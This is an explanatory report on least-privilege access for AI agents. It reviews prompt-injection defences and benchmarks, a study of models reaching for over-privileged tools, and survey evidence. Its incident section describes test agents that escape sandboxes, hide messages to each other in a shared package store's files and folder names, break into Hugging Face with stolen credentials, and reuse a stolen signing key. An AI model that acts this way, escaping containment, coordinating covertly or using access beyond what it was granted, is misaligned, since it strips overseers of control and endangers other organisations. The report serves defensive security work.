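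Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with hostile instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Task completion stayed about the same on both.

In these tests, Progent imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The solver therefore stopped nothing, and the protection came from the rules the model wrote. The first rules alone reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a security-minded reviewer checked the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

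An earlier critique, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), warned that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. With the solver, such a change requires approval, so preventing it depends on someone refusing the request.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make, and an optimisation program finds the least privileged set of scopes that covers them. A scope counts as more privileged if it allows more operations. For example, if "orders.read" allows three operations and "orders.manage" allows nine, including refunds, a plan with one order lookup leads to a request for "orders.read".

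MiniScope starts with no permissions and prompts the user to approve each scope it needs. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the approved scopes.

The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the permissions directly, commercial models scored 70 to 83 per cent for choosing the smallest set, and open-source models scored 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope made the agent 1 to 6 per cent slower. It also identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed.

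These tests measured permissions, delay and user effort. MiniScope protects against attacks by refusing any call outside the approved scopes, so it can't prevent an extra lookup within "orders.read". The plan also comes from the agent, so if the agent is following instructions in a hostile ticket and plans to email customer records to a stranger, the smallest set of scopes for that plan includes sending email, and the user would have to notice and refuse.

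Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the order system offers one scope for reading all orders and another for reading and editing today's orders. Either would let the agent look up an order placed this morning, but the first also exposes older orders and the second also allows edits, so neither is strictly narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published scope catalogues. It notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose between such options, and that MiniScope does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of excess access matters more.

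### AgenTRIM: different tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use as it works. Before deployment, it finds the tools in the agent's code, runs them to confirm what they do, and labels each one as low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and tools that change something are high risk. The tools available at each step then depend on the calls the agent proposes.

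| Calls the agent proposes | Tools available at that step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk calls | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk calls | The proposed tools and no others |
| Both kinds | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait |

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

The filter alone would not stop a misled agent from issuing a refund. If the agent proposes only that call, the refund tool becomes available, and the second model has to detect the problem. That model relies on a summary based partly on tool results, so hostile text could influence the summary too. Order lookups are low risk by default, so they stay available, even for the wrong customer's order.

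On AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacked variants, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than any of the benchmark's own defences. It also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, with or without an attack. In the AgenTRIM paper, Betser and colleagues report that Progent clearly reduced task completion, which conflicts with Progent's own results. They took competing systems' figures from those systems' papers, and Progent has been revised since, so the comparison may be out of date.

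### Causal gating: hiding risky tools until they are needed

An agent asked only to summarise an email doesn't need a tool that sends one. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose risk-aware causal gating, which hides such a tool until the task needs it and a trustworthy source has authorised its use.

Each tool needs a description of the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. For example, sending an email might require a confirmed recipient. The system then works out which tools to show:

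1. It searches for the lowest-scoring route from the current state of the task to the goal.
2. It selects the tools that can run next on that route.
3. It removes any risky tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tools remain, it shows the least risky tool that can obtain the authorisation. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for help.

The score in the first step is:

```
score = number of steps + λ × total risk
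```

Read-only tools have a risk of 0, reversible changes 1, and irreversible or externally visible actions 4. The setting λ controls how strongly the system avoids risk. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and three read-only steps score 3, so the system chooses the longer route.

Iyer and Babu built their own benchmark with 100 tools and made 240 injection attempts against each method. Their test agent obeyed any hidden instruction if it could see the tool needed to carry it out. All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool, 25 per cent succeeded when it could see only the next tool the task needed, regardless of risk, and none succeeded with gating. The agent completed every ordinary task in all three conditions.

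They repeated the last two conditions with seven language models and got the same attack results each time. Gating increased the average number of tokens processed per task from 2,101 to 2,456, or about 17 per cent.

These results largely follow from the design, since an agent can't use a tool that the system has removed. The 25 per cent figure is also the share of attack tasks (20 of 80) that the researchers built with a risky shortcut. The experiment shows that the gate works as specified, but not how much it would help in a real company, where someone would have to write an accurate description of every tool.

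The protection also fails if hostile text can supply the authorisation. For example, if a sentence in a ticket can mark a recipient as confirmed, an attacker can use it to make the email tool available to the agent. Once the tool is available, gating doesn't check what the agent writes in the email.

### PAuth: limits from the wording of the task

Limiting which tools an agent can use does not limit the inputs it gives them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three agent frameworks and found that they could limit the available tools but did not, by default, authorise each call and its inputs. An agent allowed to issue a £30 refund might therefore issue one for £300.

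Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, have each service work out from the user's request exactly which call it should receive. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Their system, PAuth, handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.
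2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Fixed rules then extract the payment that Chase should expect, which is the balance divided by four, paid to Citi, if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature and a record of how it produced the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

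If a hostile web page had caused the agent to request a $301 payment, or a payment to someone else, Chase would have asked the user first. An ordinary OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed either payment.

The researchers wrote 634 harmful calls that changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't need, or skipped conditions. PAuth stopped all of them. It also let the agent complete 100 fully specified tasks without asking the user anything.

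With their original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. One of the others asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment but didn't give the amount. The researchers' revised version sets the payment to 1,200. A busy user may not know that figure and may have wanted the agent to find it.

When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user to decide whether to allow it, so its protection depends partly on the user's answer, although the question includes the amount and recipient.

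The method should suit a request such as "refund £30 on order 4417". It would work less well for "sort out ticket 882", because the right action depends on a model's reading of the ticket. PAuth can't predict values that depend on that reading, so the staff member would have to approve them.

Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model. Every participating service receives the text of the task and pays for its own translation. The shop could instead run a trusted proxy that checks the calls and then contacts an ordinary OAuth service, so the order system would not have to change.

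### Comparing the results

The systems used different tests, so the table can't rank them.

| System | What it checks | Effect on attacks | Effect on tasks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Each call and its inputs | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Completion about the same | Model calls to write and update rules |
| MiniScope | The scope each call needs | Blocks calls outside approved scopes | Users must approve new scopes | 1–6% more time |
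| AgenTRIM | The tools and risky calls at each step | Lower success than AgentDojo's own defences | Completion higher than without it | Model calls to judge risky actions and track progress |
| Causal gating | Which tools are visible | Success fell from 100% to 0% on its own benchmark | All tasks completed at the recommended setting | About 17% more tokens than filtering without the risk check |
| PAuth | Each call, its inputs and where they came from | Stopped all 634 harmful calls | 71 of 100 tasks needed no question as first worded, 100 of 100 once fully specified | $0.002–0.038 per task for each service |

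### When a weaker tool would do

Even with limits that fit the task, an agent often has several ways to do it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose the least powerful tool that works. Each of its 544 scenarios includes three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task without the others.

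The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. The agent could then retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or use a higher-privilege one. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Newer models may behave differently.

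GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after weaker ones failed. It chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Some of this switching might be useful in practice, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also try something different. The study still counts it as unnecessary because a third weak tool was available and would have worked. The study also left out scenarios in which it wasn't clear which tool had more privilege, although real tools are often hard to rank.

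General safety training did not reliably reduce models' use of excess privileges on harmless tasks. One method made two models much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other.

Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools and retry before escalating reduced the problem, but they became less effective as tools failed. Further training aimed at this behaviour worked better. The researchers first gave models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0 per cent, with little change in its general abilities. This was still more than one scenario in four, so the shop shouldn't rely on the agent's restraint to prevent refunds.

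### Making privilege cost something

Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing the agent how much privilege each option would use, so that it can consider this when planning. They call the idea elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within boundaries its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The agent can save budget by choosing a less powerful tool or returning a permission early.

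In their illustration, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions:

```
price multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already reached)
```

One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change something or communicate with the outside. Having one of these gives a multiplier of 1.5 and having two gives 3, but the system always refuses the third. An agent that has read sensitive data still counts as having it after the permission expires, because the data is still in its working memory.

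The support agent reads customers' tickets and their orders, so it already has two of the three, and the system would block it from sending email. If the shop also counted saving a draft as changing something, the system would block that too, and the agent couldn't do its basic job. The outcome would therefore depend as much on the labels the shop chose as on the formula.

A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed charging people tokens for risky access to documents. Later schemes relied partly on employees wanting to save their budget, because spending it quickly could lead to an audit. An agent doesn't worry about audits, so Parkinson and colleagues have a separate service enforce the limits whatever the agent chooses. They present no measurements and say it is still an open question how well agents would use the prices.

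### When the generated limits are wrong

A model that writes permissions can misunderstand the task. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand using that knowledge reduced successful attacks to zero.

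The request itself can also contain harmful instructions. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the job needs. Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless, but in Anthropic's February exercise the harmful instruction was in the employee's own request. Rules based faithfully on that request could have allowed Claude to send out the AWS credentials.

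A fixed outer limit can contain such mistakes. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a maximum set of permissions for each role with a classifier that narrows them for the task and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent also lets a company write permanent rules that generated rules can't override. The shop could use a permanent rule to forbid exports of the customer list, however a request is worded.

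Even perfectly fitted permissions can allow some harmful actions. If an agent is allowed to book any of several suitable hotels, an attacker who owns one could persuade the agent to choose it. Progent also doesn't check the text of the agent's answers, so it wouldn't prevent a misleading reply to a customer.

Permissions are also difficult to fit to agents that operate software by clicking on a screen. Progent can distinguish an order lookup from a refund because they are separate tools with named inputs. An agent using the order system's website might have only one tool, which clicks at a position on the page. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting clicks to certain applications or regions of the screen, but the lookup and refund buttons might be side by side.

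Such agents may also have to choose permissions on a screen themselves. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies how the design of these screens can lead agents to choose wrongly. It counts granting too much access as an error, even if the agent completes the task, and also counts refusing access that the task needs.

### What evaluations should count

Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. A system could get a perfect score on blocked attacks alone by refusing every call.

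Small error rates add up over a task. Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets a day, each needing five permitted calls, and the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of calls at random. The chance that a ticket avoids any false refusal is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, so about ten tickets a day would have at least one. Staff who have to deal with these every day may ask for the agent to have a wider role.

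When Iyer and Babu reduced λ to 0.5, causal gating still stopped every attack, but overall task completion fell to 89 per cent. Half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because the system chose a route through that tool and then withheld it. An evaluation that counted only blocked attacks would have given this setting the same score as the one that completed every task.

Evaluations also need to count how often the user is asked a question. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of using an agent with Gmail, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the kind of user. Progent's 6 per cent isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of rule updates. It would be more useful to know how many questions a person gets in a working day and how many harmful requests they approve. In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, most approved the dangerous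 command, so an evaluation that assumes users always answer correctly will overstate the protection.

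## What do incidents and surveys show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts. It involved several failures with different causes, and least privilege would have helped much more with some than with others.

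### A shared package store at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosts internally, and many sandboxes used the same credential to access it.

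The trouble began in May, during training runs that used the store. According to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared credential let agents leave files as well as fetch packages, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

In late June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights with that credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided the test could continue. The agents kept control until their activity made the store unavailable on 4 July.

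The harm at this stage was an outage and OpenAI's loss of full control over a package store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the store again and set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

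Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined this second message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents create the folders, so narrower permissions would not have prevented the messages. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the store probably would have, because the agents could communicate only through something they shared.

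Least privilege also wouldn't have changed why the agents looked for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In one of the May training runs, a network limit made the task impossible by blocking files the agent needed from Google Drive, and the agent tried to break into the package store instead.

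A company that tightens an agent's rights should therefore give it an acceptable way to stop. If the online shop's support agent can't open an archived order, it should be able to pass the ticket to staff without the handoff counting as a failure when its performance is measured.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents had no rights inside Hugging Face's systems. They found 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, each of which allowed uploads. They then published a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing servers return its own settings, including passwords. A second flaw let them run commands on such servers.

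After that, they advanced mainly by finding credentials and using the rights attached to them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) traces this part of the intrusion using Hugging Face's published technical timeline. Delinea sells identity-security products, so it has a reason to stress credentials, but the details in the table come from Hugging Face's account of its own mistakes. A cluster here is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together.

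| What the agents reached | What it gave them | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The processing server's settings | Cloud keys and a fixed database password | Short-lived credentials, or a broker that keeps them off the server |
| The cloud metadata service | The credentials of the machine that ran the container | Blocking containers from the service, as Hugging Face now does |
| One stored group of secrets | 136 keys at once | Separate secrets, each readable only by the program that needs it |
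| The credential of an internal access broker | Administrator rights on two clusters within a second | A limited credential for each cluster |
| The key that signs identity tokens | The ability to issue valid tokens | A separate service that signs tokens and never releases the key |

The intrusion spread mainly through the broker's credential. Hugging Face had used the same credential for many clusters and given it full administrator rights. In the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, also concludes that ordinary mistakes in configuring identities turned a compromise into a serious incident.

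The two companies describe the extent of the access differently. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a highly privileged container in another. According to Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI also reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

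The known harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were taking. The agents also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

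The harm was small because of what the agents wanted, not because their rights were limited. Hugging Face believes they wanted the test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, they had little use for most of what they could reach. They issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. Someone who wanted to delete or sell data could have done much more damage with the same rights.

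Least privilege would have made it much harder for the attacker to get from the processing server to other systems, but it would not have fixed the two flaws that let the attacker take control of that server through a dataset. Such a server has to open files from strangers, and an attacker who controls it can use whatever rights it needs for that work.

In one incident, narrow permissions limited what an agent could reach. The agent took over a processing server and used the temporary credentials of the machine it ran on. The agent could use them to read information about that machine and its container, but Hugging Face's cluster refused its requests for stored secrets and wider listings. Other agents reached such secrets with different credentials, so this one narrow role didn't protect the company.

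Network limits also blocked agents, but not for long. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, but the agent then got out through the package store. At Hugging Face, an allowlist blocked an attempt to make a processing server contact the metadata service. The agents then had the server read local files, which the allowlist didn't cover.

### Would other safeguards have worked?

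OpenAI later repeated some of the tests with the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

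These results are evidence against the claim that only identities, rights and networks matter. But OpenAI designed the retests after studying the incident, and a different attack might look less familiar. The number of agents also matters, because one agent that found a way in could share it with the rest. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If a hundredfold reduction applied to those 700, about seven would still have joined.

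OpenAI concludes that least privilege remains vital but "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." It has separated the network limits on the sandbox and the cluster, and it now runs high-risk code in virtual machines.

### A signing key left behind

On 19 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, agents running a different model gained control of the package store again. Agents in earlier runs had stolen the key that signs the store's access tokens and left it, with code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used the key to issue themselves an administrator token, so they did not need a new flaw.

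The agents then gained administrator rights over a cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store and IAM service. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. During the clean-up, staff rebuilt the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Credential management was the weak layer here. Cancelling individual tokens helps little while an intruder holds the signing key, because the intruder can issue more. OpenAI would have had to replace the key as soon as it was stolen, which it couldn't do without knowing about the theft. Requiring a login to read the store and keeping each run's files separate would have made the key harder for later agents to find.

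Another group of agents that day used a publicly known flaw in Linux to escape from a container. Better access rules would not have stopped them; the remedy was to install the security update.

The identity layer did help OpenAI detect the activity. Its monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from the package store's roles, and the resulting investigation led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. Such requests are easier to notice when a role has one narrow purpose, because it has fewer legitimate reasons to make them.

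### Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's systems. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that the agents ran for less than 12 hours before finding a way in through flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. The relevant authority belonged to that software rather than to the attacking agents. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

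Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information from the company's IT, sales and human resources systems, but said it had not reached the company's source code, models or users' conversations with Claude. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, adds that the exposed information included some customers' contact and account details.

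The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

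The benefit of narrower rights would have depended on what each program needed. A sales program has no obvious need to read salaries, so if one flaw led from sales records to salaries, separate credentials with limited rights should have prevented that. But a payroll program has to hold salaries, so a flaw in it would expose them however carefully Anthropic had limited everything else.

This case also concerns software that companies often approve through the same kind of screen they use for agents. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI coding company Cognition, told The Washington Post that connecting outside applications to corporate systems is already a huge problem for everyone. If the shop's support agent has a narrow role but the ticket system's maker holds a token for the shop's whole email account, an attacker can attack the ticket system instead of the agent.

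### What incident reports leave out

A report on a successful intrusion rarely counts the attempts that access limits stopped. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and most of them never appeared on the message board. Some may have tried to leave their sandboxes and given up after being blocked once, while others may never have tried. The published figures don't distinguish between these groups, so they don't show how often the sandboxes stopped an agent that tried to leave.

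Ordinary businesses also don't usually report limits that worked. If the order system refuses the support agent a refund and the agent moves on to the next ticket, the refusal is logged, but nobody writes a report. Published cases therefore overrepresent limits that failed. Anthropic's phishing exercise and the security companies' demonstrations with marketplace skills, Cowork and AgentCore don't correct this bias, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses.

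Incidents can also go unnoticed until someone looks for them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic checked its own past tests. According to Delinea, it then disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems during misconfigured security evaluations, using techniques as simple as trying weak passwords.

It is also hard to judge what one change would have prevented, because these agents repeatedly tried something else when they were refused. A narrower role could have blocked a particular step without stopping the intrusion. Removing the 136-key store would have slowed the agents, but they might have found some of the same keys elsewhere. It is safer to conclude that broad rights made the intrusion faster and wider than to claim that any one correction would have prevented it.

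These cases also involve unusual agents. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and told it to exploit software, and Cathedral's agents were searching for a way in. A shop may more often face an agent that misunderstands a harmless request, like the assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. A narrow role should work better against such mistakes, because the agent isn't trying to get around the role's limits.

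Most of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. SANS Internet Storm Center warned early on that OpenAI's disclosure also served as marketing for its models' abilities and needed independent corroboration. Some corroboration has since appeared. Investigators at the two companies found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in their separate records. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 agent transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable and did not check OpenAI's own report.

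### The survey behind "4.5 times fewer incidents"

A survey can include companies that had no incidents, so it should allow a comparison of broad and narrow access rights. A common claim in writing about agent security is that companies that limit their AI systems to least privilege have about 4.5 times fewer incidents.

Teleport, which sells identity and access software, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025, at organisations with at least 500 employees (Teleport, 2026). Respondents whose AI systems had too many privileges reported an incident rate of 76 per cent, about 4.5 times the 17 per cent reported by those who gave AI only the privileges needed for the task.

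These rates appear to be shares of organisations that reported any incident, so they don't show how many incidents each one had. They also include suspected incidents. In *2026 Research*, an article on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) reports that 35 per cent of all respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24 per cent suspected one but couldn't confirm it.

Teleport's definition of "AI" also covered much more than agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that it included chat-based operations tools, compliance automation and incident detection.

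Teleport's announcement doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the published percentages allow an estimate. If every respondent belonged to one group or the other, and x is the share with over-privileged AI, then:

```
0.76x + 0.17(1 − x) = 0.59
x ≈ 0.71
```

That would put about 146 organisations in the over-privileged group and 59 in the other. About ten of those 59 reported an incident. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would put the group's incident rate between roughly 10 and 28 per cent, so the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

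The estimated 71 per cent is also close to the 70 per cent who said their AI systems had more access than a person would get in the same role. The comparison may rest largely on that question, which would mean it measures something slightly different from least privilege. The agent that sorts tickets overnight may need to read every ticket, although no single employee does. An agent with the same rights as an employee may still have far more access than its task requires.

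### Why the gap doesn't establish a cause

Companies that use AI heavily have more chances for something to go wrong, and they may also grant broader rights because their AI does more. This could create a large gap in incident rates between companies that grant broad rights and those that grant narrow ones, even if the rights had no effect. In an invented example, 15 per cent of light users and 80 per cent of heavy users have an incident, whatever rights they grant.

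| | Least privilege | Over-privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 80 companies, 12 with an incident | 20 companies, 3 with an incident |
| Heavy users | 5 companies, 4 with an incident | 95 companies, 76 with an incident |
| All companies | 85 companies, 19% with an incident | 115 companies, 69% with an incident |

Heavy use alone could give over-privileged companies about 3.6 times the incident rate of the others, and in that case cutting their rights would change nothing. But it takes extreme assumptions to produce a gap this wide, and there are good reasons to expect broad rights to do some harm, so heavy use probably isn't the whole explanation. The survey can't show how much of the gap heavy use accounts for.

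Incidents could also easily have influenced how security leaders judged their AI systems' access, since the same person reported both the privileges and the incidents. A leader whose company has just had an incident may review its AI systems and decide that they had too much access, while a leader with no incident has less reason to look and may assume that the access is appropriate.

In the same survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. Lower confidence wouldn't in itself prevent incidents. Pitts suggests that confident organisations have deployed more complex agents that they haven't properly secured. That explanation is sensible and could apply just as well to the gap between broad and narrow rights, so that gap should be interpreted with caution.

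Teleport says that the scope of access predicted incidents better than an organisation's maturity or the sophistication of its AI. But scope could predict incidents because it reflects something else that causes them. Pitts nonetheless first says that one factor "correlated with" fewer incidents, then says that applying least privilege "decreases" them. Sista AI, which deploys agents for businesses, goes further and calls control over access "the single most measurable lever" for avoiding trouble.

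A company with many similar agents could collect better evidence by narrowing the rights of a randomly chosen half, then counting harmful actions, near misses and failed tasks in both groups for a few months. This would also show how often the narrower rights interfered with legitimate work, which Teleport's comparison doesn't address.

### How many companies know what their agents can do?

Surveys are more reliable when they ask what controls a company has, although vendors commission many of them. In Teleport's survey, 67 per cent of organisations relied heavily on fixed credentials for AI systems, and only 3 per cent had automated controls that could act as fast as the AI. AI made infrastructure changes without human review at least once a month at 43 per cent of organisations. Another 7 per cent didn't know how often this happened.

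Record-keeping is also poor. Sista AI cites Cloud Security Alliance research in which 78 per cent of organisations had no documented policy for creating or removing AI identities, more than 16 per cent didn't track their creation, and 51 per cent reported no clear owner for them. Among software accounts in general, the research found that 1 in 20 had full administrator rights and 47 per cent had gone more than a year without a change or review.

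Estimates of the number of machine accounts per employee vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the average at 45, while a Palo Alto Networks survey of nearly 3,000 security decision-makers puts it at 109, of which 79 belong to AI agents. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agent accounts. The surveys may count short-lived copies of the same agent separately, or respondents may be guessing.

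These gaps also weaken the comparison of incident rates. If the shop had no record of which agents it runs or who is responsible for them, its security manager couldn't reliably tell whether those agents had more access than they needed, or whether one of them had caused last month's unexplained refunds.

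## How can an organisation put these limits in place?

An organisation can't limit an agent that nobody remembers installing, so the work starts with a list. For the online shop, a sensible order is:

1. List every agent and the credentials it can use.
2. Name an owner for each agent.
3. Rank the agents by blast radius.
4. Replace shared and permanent credentials.
5. Narrow each agent's role, starting from records of what it has done.
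6. Close network egress.
7. Test the limits.

The organisation identifies each agent's owner early because the owner knows what the agent is for, and nobody can rank agents or narrow their access without knowing that. It deals with credentials before roles because a leftover administrator key would bypass any new role, and a shared key would hide which agent used which right. It sets egress limits after roles because the list of permitted destinations depends on which tools each agent keeps.

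The shop should restrict dangerous agents first, though. If an agent can read every customer record and has internet access it doesn't need, the shop should cut that access the same day.

Microsoft recommends that a company do much the same work over 30 to 90 days, before it deploys more agents. The company would list its agents' identities, remove broad roles, and then introduce task-based roles, approved tools and full logs.

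### Finding and ranking the agents

OpenAI advises companies to include trials in their list of agents, and to record each agent's owner, business purpose, reachable systems and possible actions. Asking staff will miss some agents, so the shop should also check the OAuth approvals at its identity provider, the API keys at each service and the roles in its cloud account. If the order system shows a key that was used this morning but that nobody recognises, it probably belongs to an unlisted program. Someone should trace the program before cancelling the key, because it might be printing the courier labels.

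ASD and its partners recommend repeating this comparison periodically and refusing any agent or key that isn't on the list.

The owner approves changes to the agent's access and is accountable for the agent in an incident. The owner also needs a deputy, because the agent keeps running while the owner is on holiday.

OpenAI suggests ranking the agents by what each one can affect, which actions it can complete before anyone else makes a decision, and how hard those actions are to undo. The ranking may not match how important each agent seems. For example, an agent that takes meeting notes may be able to read the payroll folder if a director connected it with her own account.

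### Narrowing a role from observed use

Once each agent has its own identity, the shop can compare the rights each agent holds with the rights it uses. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity. At the highest level, companies work out each agent's minimum rights from AWS's log of the agent's calls. Software then flags unused rights and can remove them.

A log misses legitimate actions that are rare. Suppose the support agent needs to open an archived order about once a month, at random times. The chance that a log contains no example is:

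```
chance of missing it = e^(−days logged / average days between uses)

14 days:  e^(−14/30) ≈ 63%
30 days:  e^(−30/30) ≈ 37%
90 days:  e^(−90/30) ≈ 5%
```

Even 90 days won't help with seasonal work. A log that runs from June to August will contain nothing about Christmas returns.

A log can also make unnecessary access look essential. If the agent fetches a customer's whole record for every ticket when it only needs the delivery status, the log will show 200 such requests a day. The log may also contain requests that a hostile ticket caused. The owner therefore has to compare the log with the agent's stated purpose.

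| | The agent used the right | The agent didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| The job needs it | Keep it | Keep it, or grant it briefly when needed |
| The job doesn't need it | Remove it, and find out why the agent used it | Remove it |

AWS warns that reviewers often can't tell an unneeded permission from one kept for a planned change. The owner can solve this by recording a reason and an end date for each unused permission the shop keeps.

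Once the role has fewer permissions, some requests will fail. AWS lists a common mistake: adding the missing permission after every "access denied" error without asking whether the request fitted the agent's job.

### Taking the support agent from trial to production

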